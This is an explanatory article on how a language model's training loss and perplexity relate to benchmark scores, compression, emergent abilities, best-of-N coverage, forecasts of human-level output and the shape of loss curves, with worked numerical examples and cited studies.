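# Training loss as a measure of language model quality across models of different scale

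## Loss, perplexity and benchmark scores

A language model is a computer program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. During training, the model makes a prediction at every position in a very large body of text. The training loss is the average penalty for those predictions, and the penalty is smaller when the model gave the actual next token a higher probability. Developers use the loss to check whether a training run is going well and also to compare models, which is harder. If one model has a loss of 2.0 and another has 1.9, the second is the better predictor, provided the two losses measure the same thing. The losses alone don't show whether it also answers questions or writes code better.

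### The loss formula

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, fixes the list of tokens a model can predict. For OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the list has about 100,000 entries. At each position the model spreads a total probability of 1 over the whole list. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and the loss depends on the probability it gives to "chocolate". The probabilities it gives to "music" or "dogs" matter only because they leave less for "chocolate".

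Take the natural logarithm of that probability, change its sign, and average over all the tokens in the text:

L = −(1/T) × [ln q(x₁) + ln q(x₂) + … + ln q(x_T)]

Here T is the number of tokens, and q(x_t) is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position t, given the tokens before it. Statisticians call this loss the cross-entropy. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

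Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Probability given to the actual token | Penalty in nats | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| Average (the loss) | 1.15 | 1.66 |

The one bad prediction, with a probability of 0.1, accounts for half of the total loss, which is typical of a logarithmic measure. A token the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the total, while a token it gave a probability near 0 can raise the average loss by more than dozens of good predictions lower it.

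Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale. It is e raised to the loss in nats, or 2 raised to the loss in bits, which gives 3.16 in the example. If a model could split its probability evenly among 3.16 tokens at every position, including the correct one, it would have the same loss. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, developers use "log-perplexity" and "loss in nats" interchangeably.

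Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in the probability of a long passage. If one model's loss is 0.1 nats per token lower than another's, it assigns about 10% more probability to each actual token, on a geometric average. These gains multiply, so over a thousand tokens the model with the lower loss assigns the whole passage a probability e¹⁰⁰ times higher.

The loss also measures how well a model can compress text. A program that encodes text using the model's probabilities can store the four tokens above in about 6.6 bits, the sum of the last column. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon, who asked people to guess the next character of English texts and used their guesses to estimate how predictable the language is. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, point out that training a language model amounts to getting it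 to play Shannon's guessing game well.

### Training loss and held-out loss

A low loss on text that a model was trained on might only mean that it has memorised the text. Developers therefore keep some text out of training and compute the average loss on it, which is called the held-out loss, validation loss or test loss.

In the largest training runs the two figures nearly coincide, and the reason lies in the order of events. A run works through its text in batches. For each batch the model makes its predictions, the training program computes the loss, and only then does the program adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions). If no text comes round twice, every batch is new to the model at the moment of prediction, so the training loss is already a loss on unseen text. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in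 Language Models*, describe this as the common case: the corpus is so large that the model meets each piece once or a few times, and its test loss ends up almost equal to its training loss. (A corpus full of duplicate web pages would weaken the argument.)

When a model trains repeatedly on the same data, its training loss can keep falling while its validation loss stalls or rises. In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), an existing model made three passes through a set of protein data. Its training loss dropped visibly at the start of each new pass, as familiar examples came back, and finished at 0.290. Its validation loss flattened and finished at 0.470. In *MiniGPT* (2026), a small model's validation loss was lowest at step 1,750, at 1.478, when its training loss was 1.099. By step 5,000, the training loss had fallen to 0.611 but the validation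 loss had risen to 1.706, so ranking the two versions by training loss would favor the one with the worse validation loss.

Repeating the training data a few times does little harm. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), all the validation curves kept falling until the end of training with 4 passes over the data, but with 128 passes the runs that relied mostly on ordinary next-token prediction overfitted. Training loss can therefore substitute for held-out loss when a model has seen its data about once, but after heavy repetition only held-out loss is worth comparing.

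### What no model can remove

Even a perfect model would not reach a loss of zero, because the same text can continue in different ways. Suppose that half of all people who write "I really like" go on with "chocolate", a quarter with "music" and a quarter with "dogs". A model that gave exactly those probabilities would still have an average loss of 1.04 nats, which is the entropy of the next token and the lowest average any model can reach. A model that gave each word a probability of one third would average 1.10. One that gave "chocolate" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each would average 1.26, even though it correctly ranks "chocolate" as the most likely word.

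The general rule is exact:

expected loss = entropy of the text + excess

The excess, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p/q), where p is the true probability of the token that appears and q is the probability the model assigns it. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the entropy term as an "irreducible floor", the loss of the best possible predictor. The term is usually called the "irreducible loss".

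A corpus records only one continuation at each point. Where the text has "chocolate", it doesn't show what share of writers would have put "music". Measuring the loss therefore gives only the sum of the text's entropy and the model's excess loss, not each part separately. Arora and Goyal observe that separating them would require asking humans how uncertain they are. Since the entropy can't be higher than any model's loss, a measured loss is an upper bound on it. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token, so the entropy of its corpus is at most 2.56 but could be lower by an unknown amount.

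How much of an improvement a loss of 1.9 is over a loss of 2.0 depends on the entropy of the test text. If the entropy is 1.8, the better model has halved the excess loss above that entropy, from 0.2 to 0.1. If the entropy is 0.5, it has cut the excess by about 7%, from 1.5 to 1.4.

Scheibner and colleagues ran four models over the same web text and found that three of them had almost identical losses when given more than a thousand characters of context. This agreement doesn't establish that the three were close to the true entropy of the text, which is the floor on loss, and Scheibner and colleagues don't conclude that they were. Models of similar design that learned from similar text could share the same shortcomings, and the losses were still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, the longest context in the test.

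### Predicting text and passing a benchmark

A model's scale can be described by its number of parameters, its training tokens (the amount of text it processed) and its compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta released in 2024, has 1.23 billion parameters and trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives a compute of very roughly 7 × 10²² operations.

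Pretraining, or training on raw text, produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Developers then post-train the model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program rewards success. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training gives it access to that knowledge. Loss figures normally describe the base model, while most published test scores describe the post-trained model that people use.

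Those scores come from downstream benchmarks, sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems with answers that can be marked right or wrong. Arora and Goyal use a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd to explain why a better text predictor should do better on them: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader has no doubt that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer to "Who feared violence?" is zero. A model that is split evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that question, and all of it is excess. Ordinary text seldom includes such questions, but a model that misunderstands "they" will also predict the following sentences badly. Lowering the loss should reduce misunderstandings of this kind.

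Within one family of models, perplexity and benchmark scores tend to improve together. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports results for DeepMind's Gopher family, which ranges from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles fell from 41.54 to 8.12, and accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 30.1% to 74.5%. However, LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, which is itself text prediction, so a close match there is weaker evidence than a match on, say, programming would be.

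Loss and benchmark scores can also disagree because a benchmark usually counts only whether the answer was right, while the loss depends on how much probability the model gave the correct answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect with a model that answers two-way questions with the same confidence every time. Suppose one such model is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.99, and another is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.70. Their average losses are 0.93 and 0.61 nats. The less accurate model has the lower loss because the other model's loss is 4.6 nats on each mistake.

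Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) report something similar in real training runs in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on web text of low, medium and high quality, repeating the data 96 times. Better data gave better benchmark scores, but the medium-quality run had the lowest validation loss. They attribute this to overconfidence, which raises the loss without changing which answer the model ranks highest. Such heavy repetition is unusual, so the result doesn't show that loss is a poor measure in general, but it does mean that a rising validation loss doesn't prove a model is getting worse at tasks.

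### Conditions for a like-for-like comparison

Nobody can compare two losses without knowing how each was obtained. Four things have to match.

- **The same test text.** Some writing is harder to predict than other writing. Scheibner and colleagues found clearly higher losses on poetry than on Wikipedia, with the same model. A held-out set is usually a mixture as well, and a single figure hides the mixture, which is why Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, built a test that covers 546 separate domains of English and code.
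- **The same tokenizer.** The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. If a passage costs a model 600 nats in all, that comes to 3.0 per token when the tokenizer cuts it into 200 pieces and 2.4 when it cuts it into 250. Bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text itself, is the usual repair.
- **The same context length.** A model that can see more of the preceding text has less left to guess. Here the floor itself moves: in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025), the minimum possible loss depends on the language and on how much context is visible, and on nothing about the model.
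- **The same prediction objective.** Most models predict the next token from those before it. Masked diffusion models, which Ni and colleagues compared with ordinary ones, learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, using the text on both sides. Their training minimises an upper bound on the loss, not the loss itself, so a higher number may partly reflect slack in the bound.

Comparisons within a single developer's series meet these conditions most easily, but even there the tokenizer can cause doubt. The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 cover 13 base models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that all of them were evaluated on one fixed held-out set from the company's own code. But OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*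 (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a concern that the published series may not correct for this change. Raw loss figures from different developers are not comparable, because developers typically use different tokenizers and test texts.

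## What theory says a lower loss guarantees

If a model has a lower loss on a text, a program using that model can provably compress the text into fewer bits. People who watch loss figures usually want to conclude that the model has also learned more about whatever the text describes. They usually argue that nobody can keep compressing text better without capturing more of its structure. That argument is sound, but it leaves open which structure a model has captured and whether the model can use it to produce a correct answer.

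### Prediction as compression

Shannon showed in 1948 that the best code for a message has a length, in bits, of minus the base-2 logarithm of the message's probability. Arithmetic coding nearly achieves that length. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the piece for the actual token, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and so on. In the earlier four-token example, the last piece has a width of 0.01, the product of the four probabilities. Any number inside that piece identifies the text, and writing one down takes about as many bits as the loss implies, plus a bit or two for rounding. A decoder with the same model recovers the tokens by repeating the divisions and checking which piece contains the number each time.

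Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this kind of coding with Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model that had trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. (These figures ignore the many gigabytes of the model itself.)

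*tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed one billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte, including the decoder and the trained starting weights. Its 163-million-parameter model continues training as it compresses the file. The decoder repeats the same training, so the compressed file doesn't need to include the final weights.

Compressing text better requires a model to capture more of its structure. Suppose a corpus contains many multiplications, such as 17 × 24 = 408. A model that can't multiply has to guess the digits of each product, at about 3.3 bits per digit. Memorizing helps only with products that appear again, so to save those bits on new products, the model needs some procedure that computes them. The same reasoning applies to grammar, the plot of a novel and the behavior of a computer program. For this reason, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*,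 describes training a compressor as the source of a model's intelligence, which other methods mostly harness.

The argument holds fully only at the floor, where a model has zero excess loss and has captured every regularity in the text. Above the floor, loss measures how much structure a model has captured, but not which structure. Training rewards a regularity according to how often it comes up and how many bits it saves, not how useful it is. A good compressor also doesn't necessarily generate good text. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) notes that language models make competitive compressors, but predictors built from ordinary compressors perform poorly compared with modern language models. It proves an equivalence between language modeling and compression only for compressors that preserve order, meaning that if one text comes before another alphabetically, its code also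 comes before the other's.

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, puts a number on what low excess loss does guarantee. Take any yes-or-no outcome, such as "the next ten tokens contain the right answer". The probability of that outcome under the model differs from its probability in real text by at most

√(total excess ÷ 2)

where the total is the excess loss in nats added up over the tokens involved. With an excess of 0.02 per token, ten tokens give 0.2 nats and a maximum gap of 0.32. If writers of such text get the answer right 90% of the time, the model gets it right at least 58% of the time, on average over the places in the text where the question could arise. Over a hundred tokens the maximum gap is 1, so the guarantee is empty. An excess of 0.002 would stretch it to just under a thousand. Since the excess itself is unknown for real text, nobody can look up how far a given model's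 guarantee reaches.

### What the average hides

Suppose a new model's loss is 0.02 nats lower than the old one's. If every token improved equally, each probability rose by a factor of e^0.02, or about 2%, so a token at 0.50 moved to 0.51 and the model predicts slightly better everywhere. The average improvement would also be 0.02 if 99% of tokens stayed the same and the other 1% improved by 2 nats each. Those probabilities would rise by a factor of 7.4, which takes a token from 0.13 to 0.96, and the model may have acquired an ability. If the 1% are the digits in worked calculations, for example, it has gone from failing most of them to getting nearly every digit right.

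The average loss can also fall while an ability disappears. If 99% of tokens improve by 0.04 nats and the other 1%, the digits, get worse by 2 nats, the loss still drops by about 0.02, even though the probability of the correct digit falls from 0.96 to 0.13. Very rare abilities barely affect the loss. A skill that improves one token in 10,000 by 2 nats lowers it by 0.0002, too little to show reliably when the loss is reported to three decimal places.

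What matters for a particular question is the loss on its answer. The probability that the model produces answer y to question x is

p(y | x) = e^(−ℓ(y | x))

where ℓ is the loss summed over the tokens of that answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give two reasons why ℓ can't simply be read off the pretraining loss. The pretraining loss averages over all documents, and losses differ a good deal from one document to another. And if the corpus contained nothing like x, then ℓ depends on how well the model generalizes, which may vary with other things, such as its size.

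Real models with equal loss may still perform similarly, since gradual training on one large corpus may spread improvements in much the same way each time. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss scored similarly when the corpus, tokenizer and architecture were fixed. The mathematics of averages doesn't guarantee this empirical result.

### Many correct tokens in a row

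Even on a single kind of task, a steady fall in loss can look like a sudden jump in ability, because many answers count only if every token is right. If a model gives each correct token the same probability, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability raised to the power of the number of tokens.

| Probability per token | Loss per token (nats) | 1 token right | 10 tokens right | 100 tokens right |
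|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The one-token column shows a modest improvement in success rate, from 0.90 to 0.99. The same per-token improvement takes a model from usually failing to usually succeeding on ten-token answers, and raises its success rate on hundred-token answers from almost zero to more than a third.

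This arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, so they can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the sudden jumps in ability come mostly from the choice of metric. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, accuracy on an answer of n tokens is roughly e^(−n × loss per token), which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but the curves it produces resemble the published ones.

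"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. It used four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only fully correct answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly at large scale for answers of four or five digits. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to reach the right answer, the scores improved smoothly with size. Small test sets contributed to the effect, since a hundred questions will usually miss a success rate of 0.1%. With more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

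Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in a different way. On a question with two options, a model scores zero if it gives the right one a probability of 0.49 and full marks if the probability is 0.51. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formalizes this as a smoothly rising score that crosses a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact string match. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities.

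An improving Brier score is weak evidence that a model is getting better at a task. Du and colleagues measured performance on exam questions by accuracy, by the probability of the correct option and by Brier score, and all three began to improve markedly only once the pretraining loss had fallen far enough. The Brier score had also improved before that point, but they warn that this can happen without any gain on the task. For example, on a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages a Brier score of 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75 (lower is better), though neither does better than chance.

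Other replies concern jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation among the tasks that still show discontinuities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that coincide across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in the loss on individual examples during single training runs.

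Schaeffer and colleagues seem right about the arithmetic tasks, although four model sizes are few points for judging whether a curve is smooth. Their explanation also assumes that the loss on the task itself falls smoothly. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a whole corpus, which can fall smoothly even when the loss on one rare kind of token drops abruptly. So even a complete account of how metrics distort scores wouldn't let anyone forecast a particular ability from the overall loss. A follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), starts from this contrast between well-established laws for pretraining loss and much less conclusive work on specific abilities.

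### Predicting text and generating it

When loss is measured, the model predicts each token from the real text before it. If it gives the right token a low probability, the loss rises, but the model still sees the right token before predicting the next one. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own output.

A model could match the probabilities of human writers except that, at every position, it reserves 1% for tokens no writer would use. Its excess loss would be only 0.01 nats per token, yet 63% of the 100-token passages it generates would contain at least one such token. Another model could have the same excess loss because it slightly misestimates how often people choose one sensible word over another, and its passages would read well.

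Developers who can check answers can often get around occasional bad outputs through best-of-N sampling, which means sampling several answers and keeping the best one. Ten attempts at the 100-token passage give the error-prone model a 99% chance of at least one clean result. Loss is a poor guide to whether a model has a reasonable chance of producing a good answer within N attempts. For example, two hypothetical models could both have an excess loss of 1 nat per complete answer, measured against a reference that always answers correctly. Model A matches the reference on 95% of questions, but on the other 5% it gives every correct answer a probability about 500 million (e²⁰) times lower than the reference does. Model B gives every correct answer a probability about 2.7 (e) times lower than the reference does, on all questions.

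| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss per answer | 1 nat | 1 nat |
| Success with one attempt | 95% | 37% |
| Success within ten attempts | 95% | 99% |

If Model B's excess were 1.1 nats, it would have the higher loss and still win at ten attempts, with 98%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the quantity that separates these cases. They call it the coverage profile:

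Cov_N = probability that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the source of the training data, p is the probability that the source gives the response, and q is the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile is the share of responses for which p is at least N times q, so lower is better despite the name. At N = 10 it is 5% for Model A and zero for Model B. Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall of best-of-N sampling, with a number of attempts proportional to N, equals the coverage profile up to constant factors. The excess loss is the average of ln(p/q) over responses, so it gives little information about how often ln(p/q) reaches ln N or more, which is what the coverage profile measures.

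A low excess loss does put a ceiling on the coverage profile:

Cov_N ≤ excess per response / ln(N/e)

But for Models A and B the ceiling at ten attempts is 77%, far above the true values, and it gets worse for longer responses because the excess adds up over tokens. At 0.02 nats per token, a thousand-token response has an excess of 20 nats, and getting the ceiling down to 10% would take around 10⁸⁷ attempts. Chen and colleagues use a biased coin to show how badly the loss can exaggerate a problem. The coin lands heads with probability one in a thousand, and a model has seen 500 tosses, all tails. The model gives heads a probability of zero, so its expected loss is infinite, even though its coverage failure is only one in a thousand.

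Chen and colleagues' main theorem shows that if the family of models includes one that matches the data source, the model in that family that best fits the training data under the ordinary loss tends to have good coverage, and the guarantee largely avoids the penalty for long responses. So training on next-token loss may produce good coverage even though the resulting loss measures it poorly. Practical training, however, adjusts parameters in small steps and never finds the exact best fit. For a simplified class of models, they prove that plain step-by-step training can leave coverage that worsens with response length, and that rescaling the steps fixes this.

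They also trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. The prompt listed the connections, a start and a destination, and the answer was a list of nodes. In one experiment the fine-tuning data mixed two kinds of graph, one rarer than the other. Excess loss fell throughout training, but coverage improved only until around the middle and then got worse, as the model kept improving on the common kind at the expense of the rare one. With few attempts, excess loss and coverage predicted success about equally well, but with many attempts coverage was the better predictor.

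Computing coverage requires the true probabilities p, which nobody has for ordinary text, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament among saved versions of a model. For each pair, they count the held-out responses to which the rival assigns at least N times more probability. The winner is the version whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph experiment, this picked better versions than choosing the lowest loss did. However, the experiment used a small artificial task, and the theory is about best-of-N sampling. Reinforcement learning also works from a model's own attempts, but Chen and colleagues leave open what it minimally needs from the base model.

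### From excess loss to human-level output

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how small the excess loss must get before a model's output passes for expert work. In their method, which became known as the "direct approach", a judge reads a text token by token to decide whether a human or a model wrote it. The average shift in the judge's log odds per token is the divergence between the two sources, which they take from the excess loss. For an ideal judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence, the expected number of tokens is roughly 1.76 divided by that divergence, or about 176 tokens at 0.01 nats per token.

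Human judges need more text than the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the length the ideal judge needs by a "slowdown" factor. A factor of 50 would turn 176 tokens into 8,800. They call the result the model's k-performance. If a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves, a grandmaster needs about 250 moves on average to tell its play from a grandmaster's. Most games are shorter than that, so the program probably plays at about grandmaster strength. A scaling law then gives the compute needed to make the excess loss small enough for any chosen k.

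They acknowledge that their inputs are rough. Their 15th and 85th percentiles are about 10 and 289 for the slowdown, and about 3,000 and 142,000 tokens for the k-performance that would make a model "transformative". From these they derive a probability distribution over the compute that would suffice. Part of it fell below 10²⁵ operations, a level that training runs had already reached without transformative results, so they had to revise the distribution, and they say they found no principled way to do it.

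The central assumption is that a model is competent at a task if nobody can tell its work from a competent human's. Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example that if nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or a model produced a software project, the model can program. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go superbly in a style no one would mistake for a human's. A model might therefore become able to do the work long before it could pass as a human doing it, which is why Barnett and Besiroglu present their figure as an upper bound. The bound also depends on the scaling law holding over many more orders of magnitude of compute, and on the slowdown being constant, so that a judge is about equally likely to miss a misplaced comma and a false step in a proof.

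A judge trying to tell a model's output from human writing gathers evidence at a rate that depends on the divergence averaged over that output. Excess loss is averaged over human text instead, and the two averages can differ greatly. If a model matches human writing except that it reserves 1% of its probability at each step for tokens no writer would use, its excess loss is only 0.01 nats per token. Its divergence averaged over its own output is infinite, because a single such token proves that no human wrote the text.

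The loss floor is also uncertain. Barnett and Besiroglu subtract the constant term of a fitted scaling law, and in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett equates that term with the entropy of natural text under certain assumptions. A comment on LessWrong's copy of the post objects that the constant is specific to one architecture and training method and may be unrelated to the entropy of text. If the constant is higher than the true entropy, a model that reached it would still be distinguishable from a human writer, and the calculated compute would be too low to serve as an upper bound.

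## Why loss falls fast at first and then slowly

An untrained language model has random parameters and spreads its probability almost evenly over its token list. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, chose among 50,257 tokens, so a model with the same list starts at a loss of about ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. (If the loss starts far above that, the random parameters are making the model confidently wrong, and the developer usually stops to fix the setup.) The loss typically falls by more than half within the first percent or so of training, then falls slowly by another two or three nats over the rest of the run. The training procedure hardly changes, but the patterns the model still has to learn appear less and less often in the text.

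### Frequencies, then pairs, then everything else

At the start of training, a model improves fastest by learning which tokens are common, since that helps at every position. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) computed how much such simple knowledge lowers loss on the Pile, the corpus EleutherAI used to train its Pythia models. The last column below assumes four bytes per token.

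| What the predictor knows | Loss in bits per byte | Loss in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (even spread over 50,257 tokens) | 3.9 | 10.8 |
| How common each token is | 2.89 | 8.0 |
| Which token tends to follow which | 2.04 | 5.7 |

Getting from 5.7 to around 2, where well-trained models of this kind end up, takes grammar, facts and the use of longer context.

To find out when a model relies on the simple statistics, Belrose and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on two kinds of gibberish at many points in training. They generated one kind by drawing tokens at random according to their frequency in the Pile, and the other by choosing each token based only on the one before it. A Pythia run takes 143,000 steps, each consisting of one batch and one adjustment, and covers about 300 billion tokens. Loss on the gibberish reached its minimum between steps 64 and 256, when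 the run was less than 0.2% complete, and did so first on the frequency-only kind. Loss on both kinds then rose until about step 1,000, as the models learned to predict structure that the gibberish lacked.

Models retain what they learn early in training. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) isolates a small set of parameters that predicts from the previous token alone, and finds that it persists long after the full model has stopped predicting this way. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that small models rely on single-token frequencies for longer than large ones do, and that models continue to over-predict common words even late in training.

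### The bump

Early in training, the loss curve briefly gets steeper again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) reports this between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, one or two percent of the way through a large run, and connects it to induction heads. These are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the ending of "Dursleys" becomes much easier to predict during this period because the name has already appeared. The "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" becomes harder to predict, because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

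Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Before the bump in the loss curve, loss on the later token was lower by less than 0.15 nats. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump. When they changed the architecture so that a single layer could form these heads, one-layer models also learned to use their context. Disabling the heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of this ability. They ran no such experiments on large models and had as few as 15 snapshots per run, so the evidence there is that the heads and the ability appeared at about the same time.

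Belrose and colleagues' results fit this timing. The larger models' loss on their gibberish text began to fall again after about step 1,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens. They suggest that these models had started to pick up the statistics of each passage from the passage itself.

The bump matters when comparing models by loss because, at least among small models, the loss curves of deeper models first separate from that of a one-layer model at the bump. Before it, a model that will never learn to copy from context has about the same loss as one that will soon learn to.

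Models learn other abilities in stages too. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, tested OLMo checkpoints on translation with examples in the prompt. The model could predict the second token of an answer well before it could predict the first. Its average loss on the answers could therefore fall while it still could not predict the first token.

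### Discrete skills and the long tail

For the rest of the run, the loss roughly follows a power law, meaning that the excess loss shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of steps doubles. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose an explanation. They assume that what a model learns comes in discrete skills, each either learned or not, and that the model learns the most frequently useful skills first. If k is a skill's rank in that order, the share of predictions that need it is

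p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that each skill, once learned, lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. After n skills, the excess loss is proportional to the sum of p_k over all the skills still missing, which is approximately proportional to n^−α.

The remaining step is to link n to training time. A skill that comes up half as often gets half as much practice per step, so the number of steps needed to learn skill k is proportional to 1/p_k, or k^(α+1). After S steps the model has therefore learned a number of skills proportional to S^(1/(α+1)), and

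excess loss ∝ S^(−α/(α+1))

With α = 0.4, the exponent is about −0.29. After ten times as many steps, the model has learned 5.2 times as many skills, but its excess loss has fallen by only 48% because the new skills are rarer.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that this can happen. It had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even, and the frequency of the subtasks followed the power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, in line with the formula.

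Michaud and colleagues recorded Pythia models' losses on about 10 million tokens of real text. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly as models got larger, but on most it improved at several model sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills at once. That's plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any gradual curve could be a sum of small jumps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory so that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original version usually predicts a slower fall in loss with training steps than actually occurs.

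The shape of the loss curve's tail can't show which mechanism causes it, because other mechanisms also produce power laws. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* derives one for cases where the next token is nearly certain. In those cases, the loss function and the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities make loss fall as training time to the power −1/3.

### Reading the tail

Here is an invented run that follows the formula with α = 0.4 and has a loss floor of 1.5 nats.

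| Steps | Excess loss | Loss | Drop since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.60 | 3.10 | |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 2.33 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.43 | 1.93 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.22 | 1.72 | 0.21 |

On a chart with an ordinary horizontal axis, the drop from 3.10 to 2.33 takes up less than 1% of the width, and the last 90% of the chart shows a line that sinks by 0.21. It looks as if the model has stopped learning. On a logarithmic axis, each tenfold increase in steps gets the same width, so the decline stays visible throughout. If the vertical axis shows the excess loss and is also logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line. (Plotting this for a real run requires an estimate of the floor, and a wrong estimate bends the line.)

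A given gap in loss means much more at the end of this run than at the start. Lowering the loss by 0.05 takes about 12% more steps at step 1,000, but 2.4 times as many steps in total at step 1,000,000. If the quantization model is right, the language model also acquires about four-fifths of its skills in the last 90% of the run, while its loss falls by only 0.21. These are the rarer skills, and they may include much of what benchmarks of difficult work test, though only experiments can show whether scores rise that late.

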